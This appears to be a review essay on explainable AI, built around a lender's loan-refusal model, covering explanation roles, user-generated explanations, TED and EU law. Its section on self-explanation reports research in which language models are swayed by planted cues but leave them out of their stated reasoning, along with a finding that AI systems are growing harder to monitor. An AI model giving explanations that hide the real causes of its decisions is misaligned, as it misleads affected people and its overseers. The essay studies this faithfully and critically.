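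Participants repeatedly said that they needed to talk to people. One had found it very helpful to sit next to the developers and ask them basic questions, but said that this was often unrealistic. A conversation is easier than a document in that the developer doesn't have to guess which contrast the other person has in mind, because that person can ask again. So these comments don't necessarily conflict with the finding by Nahar and colleagues that developers explain badly.

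Hoffman and colleagues also found that a person's role did not reliably predict what they wanted explained. Nearly all the participants had held more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same information. Even with a table of users' needs by role, the lender would still have to ask its loan officers what they wanted. Some might want technical details, while others might only want to know when to distrust the score.

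Hoffman and colleagues used the interviews to compile a "playbook" for developers. For each group, it lists what people want explained, which people and information they need access to, and what the explainer should be careful about. They suggest, for example, that an organisation could require every finished system to include a way for users to send its developers questions. They also recommend a tutorial that describes the training data and includes exercises in which users discover the system's errors.

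The playbook is more useful for loan officers than for applicants. All 18 participants were recruited through professional contacts and had postgraduate degrees and experience with AI or autonomous systems. None of them was in the position of an applicant refused a loan by an unfamiliar system.

### Dividing the work

None of these studies compares developers, designers and mixed teams on the same task, so the evidence for any division of labour is indirect. It favours giving developers the work that requires access to the model and designers the work that requires knowledge of the recipient. Both groups should begin before the lender chooses its model, because the questions people ask may affect which model is suitable.

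Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022), in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, describe six activities that a team could organise in this way. They derived the activities from 79 papers and then interviewed 19 software practitioners, all of whom recommended a user-centred process. The study does not assign the activities to professions, but the lender could, as follows.

| Activity | Who would lead it | What they would do |
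|---|---|---|
| Defining the vision | Managers, with both groups | Decide whether the system needs explanations, and what for |
| Analysing stakeholders | Designers | Interview applicants and loan officers about what they want to know |
| Analysing the back end | Developers | Find out whether the network can answer those questions, or whether a readable rule would be better |
| Analysing trade-offs | Both groups | Weigh the benefits against costs such as delay or too much information |
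| Designing the explanation | Designers | Draft several versions of the refusal letter |
| Evaluating it | Designers, with developers watching | Test whether applicants understand the letter |

For the evaluation, Chazette and colleagues suggest comparing how users think the system works with how its designers intended them to understand it. At the lender, this comparison could show that applicants mistook an attribution of −3 for the number of points they needed. Eight of the 19 practitioners said it would help the whole team understand the difficulties if everyone took part in the evaluation and saw what users had said.

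The practitioners were discussing an imaginary self-driving car project, and Chazette and colleagues have not tried the full process on a real system. Their evaluation also focuses on users' feedback, which cannot show that an explanation is faithful. The lender should therefore have a developer check the final wording against the network.

Suppose a developer finds that the network would have approved the applicant if she had earned another 5,000. A designer might put this in her letter as "Earn another 5,000 and we will approve your loan", which applicants would probably understand. But the developer's result covers only this application and this version of the network. The promise could be false by next year if she misses another payment or the lender retrains the network. Testing the letter with applicants would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, but the developer could correct it before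 the letter went out.

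## Should users produce explanations?

A lender could leave some of the explaining to loan officers and applicants instead of guessing what they want to know. A user can work out an explanation alone from what the system shows, or users can explain the system to one another. People who know the subject can also write reasons for a model to learn and reproduce.

### Working it out alone

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, compared how conference papers on language, computer vision, neural networks and cognitive science used words such as "explain". Some papers meant understanding how a system works, while others meant understanding how it handled a particular input. This led them to distinguish three kinds of system by how much each gives a user to reason with.

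An opaque system, or black box, returns an output with no sign of how or why it was produced. In an interpretable system, a user can study and understand the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs. A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, that help the user relate the output to the input. The user has to put these symbols together, and the easier this is, the more comprehensible the system is.

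The lender's network is opaque, and the lender's written rule is interpretable to anyone who can do the arithmetic. The network would become comprehensible if it printed "two missed payments" and "three years in the job" beside the refusal, even though its workings would still be hidden.

Doran and colleagues think that the better kind of system depends on the user. A doctor talking to a patient is like a comprehensible system, because she mentions the main test results without explaining how the tests work. With colleagues, she can be more like an interpretable system and explain in technical terms how the symptoms and results lead to the diagnosis. They also accept that an incomplete account may be better for the patient, for example if it leaves out worrying details that don't affect the treatment.

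However, neither kind of system produces an explanation by itself. Doran and colleagues warn that leaving this step to users can be dangerous, because people with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. Given the two printed phrases, a loan officer who has seen many new employees default might blame the applicant's short time in her job, while the applicant might blame her missed payments. The phrases do not show which explanation is right.

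Doran and colleagues therefore propose a fourth kind, the truly explainable system, which does the reasoning itself. A reasoning engine would combine the symbols with a knowledge base of how the concepts are related. For the loan, the knowledge base might record recent missed payments as a sign of trouble with repayment, and the engine could use this to derive the reason for the refusal. They present this system as a goal and suggest that research on extracting symbolic rules from neural networks might help to reach it.

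Such a system could give everyone the same explanation, but that explanation could still be wrong. It would rely on the background knowledge of whoever wrote the knowledge base instead of the user's. The network might also have refused the applicant because of a pattern missing from the knowledge base. Sokol and Flach's view that either party can do the reasoning seems more flexible, because an engineer may reason better from the raw evidence than any engine could for her.

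### How people misread transparent models

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether users reason most reliably when they can read the model itself. One study had 168 participants who worked in schools, and the other had 168 who worked in real estate. The models in the schools study predicted which students would fail, and those in the housing study predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

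Each participant saw one readable model and one black box. The readable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and some participants saw it with a SHAP chart. Everyone also saw how important each input was to the model overall. Participants then had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and pick the input that mattered most overall.

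Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task, but individual models differed. People who saw the tree were the worst at picking the most important input. Many chose the input in the question at the top or in one at the end of a branch, even though they had clear information about which inputs mattered. People seem to have had more trouble with the housing tree than the schools tree. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the house's grade. In the schools study, 65 of the 83 people who saw the tree chose the same input, the student's first-year grade.

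People who saw the linear formula were good at picking the most important input but relatively poor at predicting individual outputs. Bell and colleagues suggest this is because a formula describes how a model works in general, while a prediction requires thinking about one case.

In the loan rule, missed payments have the largest weight, −3, but income makes the largest contribution to the refused applicant's score (8 − 6 + 3). Her income counts in her favour, so it can hardly be the reason for her refusal. A reader who looked only at the weights might wrongly assume that missed payments contribute most to every score. Bell and colleagues did not test this particular mistake, so the example only illustrates how a transparent formula can mislead.

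About a third of the time, participants reported being confused by a model. In the schools study, confused participants were much worse at predicting outputs, except when they saw the black box without SHAP. Bell and colleagues think the extra information overloaded these participants. That is plausible, but people who found the task hard for other reasons might also have reported more confusion and made worse predictions.

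The studies have other limits. The question about the most important input came with one student's or house's details, and some participants answered about that case instead of the whole model. Bell and colleagues accept that this probably made the scores too low. Participants' answers also had no consequences for a real student or house. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises the research as showing that interpretable models are not inherently more explainable. This is a fair summary of the results on the two tasks, but a readable model makes it much easier for an engineer to trace a wrong prediction step by step.

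*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants on whether people can tell when a model is wrong. The models made identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether participants could see how they worked. Participants who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. This is a serious problem for a lender that relies on its loan officers to overrule the model's bad decisions.

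*(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) calls transparency "necessary but insufficient" for comprehensibility in its subtitle. These experiments support the claim that it is insufficient, but give less support to the claim that it is necessary, at least if predicting a model's output counts as comprehending it. Participants in both of Bell and colleagues' studies predicted the output best when the model was a black box.

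### Users explaining the system to one another

A user who studies a model alone has nobody to correct her if she misreads it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* uses the term "participatory explanation" for a cooperative process in which the explainer and the learner each need an idea of what the other understands. Users can also explain models to each other in this way, and some already do.

In *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, Kou and Gui (2020) studied a forum for players of the online game *League of Legends*. An AI system punishes abusive players with anything from a chat ban to a permanent suspension, but the game's maker had not published the details of how the system decides. In the 112 discussions (3,970 comments) that Kou and Gui analysed, players explained the community's rules, speculated about how the system worked and advised each other on what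 to do next.

The players were often well placed to explain the rules. For example, when one punished player had repeated someone else's hate speech in retaliation, another player explained why this was still unacceptable. They were less well placed to explain the system itself. One claimed that a suspension required offences in at least three games, but Kou and Gui could not verify such numbers. Players also disagreed about whether the system considered the context of a remark and how long a punishment stayed on someone's record.

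Some of the reasoning was circular. One player told another that he must have broken a rule because the system had punished him, which assumes the system was right. People refused loans could easily make similar mistakes on a forum, since each would know little more than their own application and its result.

Mamun (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems*, gave users much more evidence. He built a website for what he calls collaborative explainable AI, where people who use an AI system post what they have learned about it and comment on each other's posts. He tested it with an image classifier, using photographs of tools shown in ten conditions, such as inside a leafy frame or converted to a sketch. One group browsed the classifier's results and posted what they noticed under headings such as "What can't it do?" Another group independently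 listed almost the same observations.

The posts were mostly accurate. Two raters agreed that 66 of 79 statements were correct and that only one was incorrect. To check that the raters were not approving everything, Mamun added 18 statements that were true of a different classifier, and both raters accepted only one of these.

He then asked 69 students multiple-choice questions about how the classifier would handle certain tools in certain conditions. Some students could browse the images and the classifier's results, while others could search the explanations that earlier users had written.

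| Measure | Browsing examples | User-written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Answers that students said they had guessed or found by other means | 5% | 14% |
| Accuracy without those answers | 55% | 73% |

The two groups took about the same time. The difference of 11 percentage points on all questions is a fairer comparison than the difference with guesses excluded. Students probably guessed when they could not find a relevant post, so excluding guesses removes more of the difficult cases from the group that used the posts.

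In a second experiment, 43 students rated both kinds of material for satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and trust. The user-written explanations scored higher on all four. However, the researchers had already selected the relevant posts and example images, so the ratings do not show how satisfied people would be if they had to find the explanations themselves.

Mamun acknowledges that he tested the website under ideal conditions, because students could find the answer to every question both in the posts and by browsing. The students only read explanations that others had written, so the experiments do not show whether writing or discussing explanations improves understanding.

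*Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) suggests that approaches like this could either add to algorithmic explanations or replace them. *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* (Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2022), which reports the experiments, concludes that collaborative explanations may provide useful support that the dominant approaches do not. But the experiments compared collaborative explanations with browsing examples, not with a method such as SHAP, so they provide little evidence for replacing algorithmic explanations.

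The content of the posts is another reason to use both. Two raters sorted 95 entries by the question each entry answered, and agreed that 69 answered "what" and only 9 answered "why". One user used the heading "Why didn't it do x?" for a post saying that the classifier tended to mistake a tool for a plant when a frame covered part of the tool. This is a useful warning, but it does not explain why the classifier makes the mistake.

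Loan officers could benefit from warnings of this kind. One officer might post that the network gives strangely low scores when somebody enters a monthly income instead of an annual one, and her colleagues would know to check the figure. But the officers would still need another method to explain why the network refused a particular applicant whose details were correct.

Discussion does not always improve understanding, either. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 43 people, 12 working alone and the rest in eight groups. The participants used 36 question-and-answer explanations written by the researchers to learn about an algorithm that predicts the employment chances of job-seekers in Austria. They then completed several tasks and decided whether a public agency should use the algorithm.

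The people who worked alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but they missed having others to talk to. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and find arguments for and against the algorithm. This was a small interview study, but it suggests group discussion may be more useful for deciding whether a lender should use a network at all than for working out how the network handles a particular case.

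### Teaching a model to give people's reasons

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) propose in *TED* that people write explanations in advance, as part of the model's training data. They compare their method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, to training a new loan officer. A supervisor shows the officer some applications and says whether to approve or reject each one, and why. The officer later decides new cases and gives similar reasons.

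In TED, each training case contains the inputs (X), the decision (Y) and a person's explanation of the decision (E). The simplest version combines Y and E into a single label, as in these invented cases.

| Income | Missed payments | Years in the job | Decision | Officer's reason | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 | 4 | Refuse | Poor payment record | Refuse/payment record |
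| 20,000 | 0 | 1 | Refuse | Income too low | Refuse/income |
| 50,000 | 1 | 4 | Approve | Good income and steady job | Approve/income and job |

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains a model to predict the combined label from the inputs. For each new application, the model predicts a combined label, which a program splits into a decision and a reason. With enough training cases, the model might return "refuse/payment record" for the applicant with two missed payments, and her letter would give her payment record as the reason.

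The reasons do not have to name any of the model's inputs. An officer could write that the information in an application is not trustworthy, even if no single input measures this. The model cannot invent new reasons, so an auditor could see every reason the lender might give. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found experts often need no more time to provide labels with explanations than to provide labels alone.

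Hind and colleagues tested TED on about 10,000 applications for credit secured on people's homes. The data contained no explanations, so the researchers generated some from two rules about factors such as existing debt. The rules were only 72% accurate at predicting who would repay, and the researchers changed the recorded outcomes that disagreed with them. TED then predicted the correct explanation 99.4% of the time. Adding explanations also raised its accuracy on the decisions from 99.2% to 99.6%. Hind and colleagues admit that these figures may be artificially high. The test shows that a model can learn two simple rules, but not that it can learn the reasons of real loan officers, who may be inconsistent.

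Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, tried to make the test more realistic. They added random variation to imitate officers who disagree or make mistakes. Accuracy fell gradually as they added more. In another test, they removed the explanations from 90% of the training cases and filled them in with a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell only slightly with most of the learning algorithms they tried, but these explanations also came from rules. The researchers leave open what to do if the model predicts a decision and an explanation that conflict, which could happen if people added explanations to decisions somebody else had already recorded.

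Codella and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions that a non-expert had sorted into 47 groups by how similar they looked, and treated each group as an explanation of the diagnosis. The best version of TED for this task chose the correct group about 45% of the time, and a different version gave the most accurate diagnoses, at about 73%. With 47 groups, 45% is much better than chance but far below the results with rules. Grouping similar pictures is also different from giving reasons, so this test does not show how well TED would learn explanations written by doctors.

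Even perfect accuracy in these tests would not make TED's explanations faithful, because the tests only compare the model's reasons with those in the data. Suppose nearly everyone the officers refused for low income had also been in their job for less than a year. The model might learn to predict "refuse/income" from the short time in the job. It would usually give the expected reason, but it might also refuse a high earner who had just changed jobs and give low income as the reason.

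Predicting the decision and the reason together ensures that they match each other as they did in the training data, but it does not ensure that the factor named in the reason influenced the decision.

Hind and colleagues say that TED is meant to replicate the reasoning of a person who knows the field, not to probe the model's reasoning. Its output is therefore better described as a justification than an explanation. For the high earner, it would fail even as a justification, because the statement about her income would be false.

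It is also unclear how far TED lets users produce explanations. Hind and colleagues say its explanations will suit their recipients because someone who knows the field writes them. But at the lender, loan officers would write the reasons for applicants, and reasons that make sense to an officer could confuse a first-time borrower. Hind and colleagues therefore suggest writing several versions for readers with different levels of knowledge.

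They also hope that asking for reasons will help expose bias, since people may find it harder to justify a biased decision. This could work if someone checks the reasons against the applications. Otherwise, an officer who refused people out of prejudice could write "short time in the job" each time, and the model would learn to give later applicants the same innocent-sounding reason.

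## Should AI systems explain themselves?

A model trained with TED can only repeat reasons that people have already written, but a language model can write its own. If a lender used one to assess applications, a refused applicant could ask why, get an answer in plain English, and then ask whether another year in her job would help. An engineer could ask about the same refusal and get a more technical answer. Nobody would have to predict their questions or design a separate chart for each person.

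*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, describes self-explaining language models as a continuation of MYCIN's explanation system. But MYCIN printed the rules behind its conclusions, whereas a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Its explanation may be easier to read than MYCIN's but may also be less closely related to how the system reached its answer.

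### Conversations about explanations

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether conversation helps people understand explanations, before trying to build a chatbot for the purpose. They showed 120 people explanations of image classifiers, made either by LIME or by Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that influenced a prediction. Half the participants then discussed an example by text with a human expert they thought was an AI system. The other half studied the same material alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

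Everyone took the same test before and after. Participants saw how three classifiers had labelled five images. The classifiers gave identical labels, so participants had to use the explanations to work out which would be most accurate on new images. For example, a classifier that relied on a cat's head and body was a better choice than one that also relied on the background.

| Explanation method | Correct choices before and after a conversation | Correct choices before and after reading alone |
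|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38%, then 53% | 37%, then 40% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%, then 92% | 81%, then 79% |

People who had a conversation also reported more trust in the explanations. Many of their questions were about basics that a fixed explanation written by an expert might well skip, such as what a deep learning model is. The researchers had chosen images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so the test shows that conversation helped people interpret the explanations, but not that the explanations were faithful.

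In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with a chatbot called EMCEE. They started with LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles both images and text, and had it generate practice conversations about explanations. A second model removed replies that seemed false, and the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on the rest. They repeated this cycle five times.

Of sixty people who took the same kind of test, twenty talked to EMCEE, twenty to the original LLaVA-1.5, and twenty read alone. Across four explanation methods, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with LLaVA-1.5 and 2 with reading. Only five people in each group saw any one method, so the results for individual methods are much less certain than the overall pattern.

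Annotators judged about 83% of a sample of EMCEE's answers factually correct, compared with about 72% for LLaVA-1.5. Although roughly one in six of EMCEE's answers was wrong, people who used it trusted the explanations more.

A loan officer also has to know when to overrule the system. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, one of two menu-driven chats, or a free-form chat run by a language model.

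When participants were right at first and then received wrong advice, they kept their own decision an average of 57% of the time with advice alone, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language-model chat. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The language-model group spent the longest on the study and was the worst at identifying which inputs most influenced the system. In their abstract, He and colleagues say that conversation improved understanding more than the dashboard did, but their main test of this found no significant difference.

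These results don't necessarily contradict the image studies. People choosing between classifiers saw explanations that pointed to the right answer, while people judging loans also saw explanations of bad advice. A chat that makes explanations easier to follow may help people choose between classifiers but harm people's judgments about loans.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

In all three studies, the person or chatbot was explaining another system. When a language model explains its own decision, it may have no SHAP values or other measurements to work from. Researchers usually test such explanations by planting a cause that they know about. For a model that decides loans, the experiment would go as follows:

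1. Give the model an application and record its decision.
2. Add a cue that should not settle the matter but may sway the model, such as a note that a senior colleague would refuse this applicant.
3. Run the model again and pick out the cases in which the decision changes to match the cue.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

Suppose the model approves an application without the note, refuses the same application with it, and gives the applicant's missed payments as the reason. Both versions included the missed payments, so they cannot account for the change, and the explanation has left out something that does.

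Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did an influential early version of this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose (A) more often on new questions, and the reasoning they wrote to support that choice hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

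In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These models mentioned hints more often than the earlier ones had, but still left them out in most cases.

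Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a much blunter cue to 2,116 multiple-choice questions: a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three of the four models tested gave that answer about 22% of the time without the sentence, and the rate rose by 64 to 68 percentage points when it was included. The models then had to complete a sentence explaining their choice. One model attributed the answer to the expert in 6.4% of cases, and the other three did so in 1.8% or fewer.

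These were small, openly available models, so the figures may not apply to the best commercial ones. The models also explained their answers afterwards, so a direct comparison with Anthropic's figures would be unfair. But a lender would be relying on after-the-fact explanation if an applicant asked its model why she had been refused.

The same method works for matters of judgement. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and includes only those where the community decided that they had. The cue is a remark that an expert disagrees with that verdict. Loan decisions can involve similar judgements, such as whether an applicant's account of a missed payment is convincing.

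### What the cue test can miss

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions an added word that changed the model's decision or omits one that didn't. In its example, a model judges a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, then judges him again after the researchers add that he did so "secretly". If the word made no difference, an explanation that cites the secrecy is unfaithful. Penalizing such mentions as well as omissions prevents a model from passing by listing everything in the prompt.

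Chance is another complication. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. If a model refuses once after a note is added, it might therefore have refused without the note. Chance is less of a problem for Eftekharizadeh's main result, since random variation is unlikely to move thousands of answers towards the option that the cue named.

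It is also hard to know why an explanation omits a cue. The computation that writes the explanation may never use the cue, or it may use the cue without naming it. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of the second possibility in the models' activations. In one model, he found a direction that identified the cue very accurately, and altering the activations along that direction shifted the model's output while it was explaining. This shift does not clearly show that the explanation depended on the cue, because a direction found with scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, even though it should have carried no information about which cue was present.

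One result in the fourth model passed his main check, but the edits he compared there differed in size. He concludes that the question remains open. The experiment does show that an accurate internal marker for a cause is weak evidence that the explanation uses it.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. With the final attribution removed, the reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers. If a lender's model wrote nearly the same reasoning for an approval and a refusal, the applicant could learn little from it about what made the difference. GPT-4o was an exception because its reasoning did change with its answer, and some of the other models had too few pairs to judge. A general measure of similarity might also miss a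 small change in wording that reversed an argument.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee with monitors, which typically review a system's actions and its visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Some evidence also favours self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether they help other AI models predict what the explaining model will do. They helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Very weak models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not consistently more useful.

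This is compatible with the cue experiments. Suppose the lender's model nearly always refuses people with two missed payments but sometimes follows a colleague's opinion. An explanation that mentions only missed payments would help an observer predict most decisions, but it would be wrong about an applicant whose refusal depended on the opinion. A regulator studying the lender's general policy might still find such explanations useful, but the applicant needs one that is correct about her own refusal.

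### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to describe themselves more accurately. They found the correct answers to questions about a model by experimenting on it, trained a copy of the model to give those answers, and tested the copy on new questions.

| Question | How the researchers found the correct answer |
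|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this internal feature? | They looked for the description that best predicted when the feature would be active |
| Would the output change if other activations replaced these ones? | They replaced the activations and ran the model again |
| Would the answer change without this hint in the prompt? | They removed the hint and ran the model again |

The next table shows how often different explainers correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's output would change and what the new output would be.

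| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so training made a large difference. Qwen3-8B also explained itself better than Llama-3.1-8B explained it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

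Their results for internal features make this less clear. Llama-3-8B described the features of its close relative Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did itself, and both did better than Qwen3-8B. Having similar internals may matter more than being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such an advantage follows from the architecture, since a model can process its own activations directly while another model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage does not show introspection in the psychological sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites Song and colleagues, who found that models predict the randomness setting used to generate their own text no better than they predict other models' settings.

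Whether this counts as introspection matters less to a lender than whether the descriptions are accurate. A more practical problem is that training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so it may learn to describe its behaviour before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, therefore added a penalty for changes in behaviour:

training loss = error in reproducing the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

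Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour changed a little. When the old and new behaviour needed different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time in a test with hints, 82% in a test of moral judgements and 63% in a test of refused requests. This is surprising because all the explanations used in training described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

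Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts. Changes that had a larger effect on the model's answer also tended to have a larger effect on its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and explanation share some computation. But Eftekharizadeh's results are a reason for caution, because activations that matter for almost any output could also affect both.

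So far, this training has mostly covered questions whose answers researchers can check by experiment. A model that accurately predicts the effect of removing a hint may still give a loan applicant a wrong explanation, such as that her employment looked insecure. Where an experiment is easy, the lender can run it instead of relying on the model's explanation.

### Explanations from logs and explicit models

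Engineers who build self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own behaviour as conditions change, approach self-explanation differently. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies, many of them about autonomous vehicles, smart homes and similar systems. In much of this work, a system bases its explanations on a log of what it did or an explicit model of how it works. The truly explainable systems that Doran and colleagues proposed, which would reason from a knowledge base, belong to the same tradition.

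One influential design, MAB-EX, has four steps: monitor the system, analyse its behaviour, build an explanation from an abstract model of the system, and explain the behaviour to a particular audience. A lender could do this with its written rule. A program would log the applicant's three values and her score of 5, calculate that she had missed approval by one point, use the rule to work out that another year in her job would have been enough, and put this in a letter. The letter would be faithful as long as the log was accurate and the program used the rule that determined the decision.

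Beyer and colleagues define self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour while in use. An explanation must include the important features, at least one reason and the steps that shaped the behaviour. Only 24 of the 105 studies met this definition, even with some leniency. They excluded systems that only keep logs, because the user still has to interpret the records, and LIME and SHAP, because a ranking of inputs does not give a reason. They allow a separate component to do the explaining if it is part of a larger system, so the coffee machine and smart-home app in Leue and colleagues' example could count as one self-explaining system.

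They also propose six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Level 3 adds explanations for different audiences, and Level 4 adds follow-up questions or explanations that improve themselves. Levels 3 to 5 exist only as concepts or partial prototypes.

Language models have almost the opposite strengths. They can adapt an explanation to its audience and answer follow-up questions, but a system that explains itself only on request reaches Level 1 at best. But the levels do not measure faithfulness. One of the 24 studies prompts a language model to judge whether a web address is fraudulent and to justify its verdict in 40 words. Such a prompt can produce a readable explanation, but it does not ensure that the explanation is true.

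Logs and explicit models are less useful for a large neural network, because nobody could interpret a complete log and an explicit model would usually be only a surrogate. They work best when engineers already know how the system makes its decisions.

### Convenience and independent checks

Self-explanations are easy to produce and use. Li and colleagues note that other interpretability methods are hard for non-experts to use and may require developers to build a special interface, whereas a language model can explain itself in the same conversation. A lender could offer self-explanations to every applicant, including those who would never ask to meet a loan officer.

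A drawback of having AI systems explain themselves is that the system under examination also supplies the evidence. This can cause problems even without any attempt to deceive. Suppose a lender's model misreads a payslip and takes a monthly income for an annual one. It may refuse the applicant and then tell her that her income was too low, which is consistent with the figure it misread. She could discover the mistake if her refusal letter gave that figure, but asking the model whether it was sure might only produce a more persuasive version of the same error.

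Human loan officers can also be wrong about their own reasons, so lenders have reason to check their decisions independently as well. A language model makes this problem worse because it can produce a polished explanation for every case, and the loan experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people may then stop relying on their own correct judgements. The chatbot in that experiment already had results from established explanation methods, so giving a language model better evidence may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

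Li and colleagues warn that more accurate self-descriptions could make this worse by encouraging people to build oversight around them. They think self-descriptions should always be used alongside other methods, and that in high-stakes cases people must check them with more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model.

A lender could test each claim in a refusal letter written by its model before sending it. If the letter says that another 5,000 of income would have been enough, a separate program can add that amount to the applicant's income, run the application several times and block the letter if the model still refuses her. If the letter says that she "seemed unreliable", the program has nothing definite to change, so the lender should leave that sentence out until someone has established what in her application it refers to and whether it affected the decision.

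## Who must explain under laws and standards?

The law generally makes an organisation responsible for explaining a decision, and lets it choose whether developers, designers or a language model produce the explanation. Which organisation must give the refused applicant an explanation depends on where she lives, who built the model and whether a person took part in the decision.

### The right of access in EU data protection law

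The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, puts the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. If a controller makes an important decision about a person entirely automatically, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, Article 22(3) also gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

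The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its non-binding preamble. In 2023, Gyevnar and colleagues described the existence of a "right to explanation" as contested. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, the company said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything more.

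An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The CJEU held that the controller must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the controller from explaining it. For a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

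The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A justification, such as the fact that people who miss payments often default, would not meet this requirement. A printout of the network's settings would be faithful but unintelligible. The written loan rule might be acceptable because it is not a complex formula, though the lender would be wise to explain it in words.

A counterfactual explanation fits the judgment well. The lender could tell the applicant that another 5,000 of income or another year in her job would have been enough. But she also has to understand which data the network used, and neither counterfactual would show whether it had considered, for example, her sex. A careful lender would therefore also list the inputs in its letter.

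Trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but the controller cannot decide this alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

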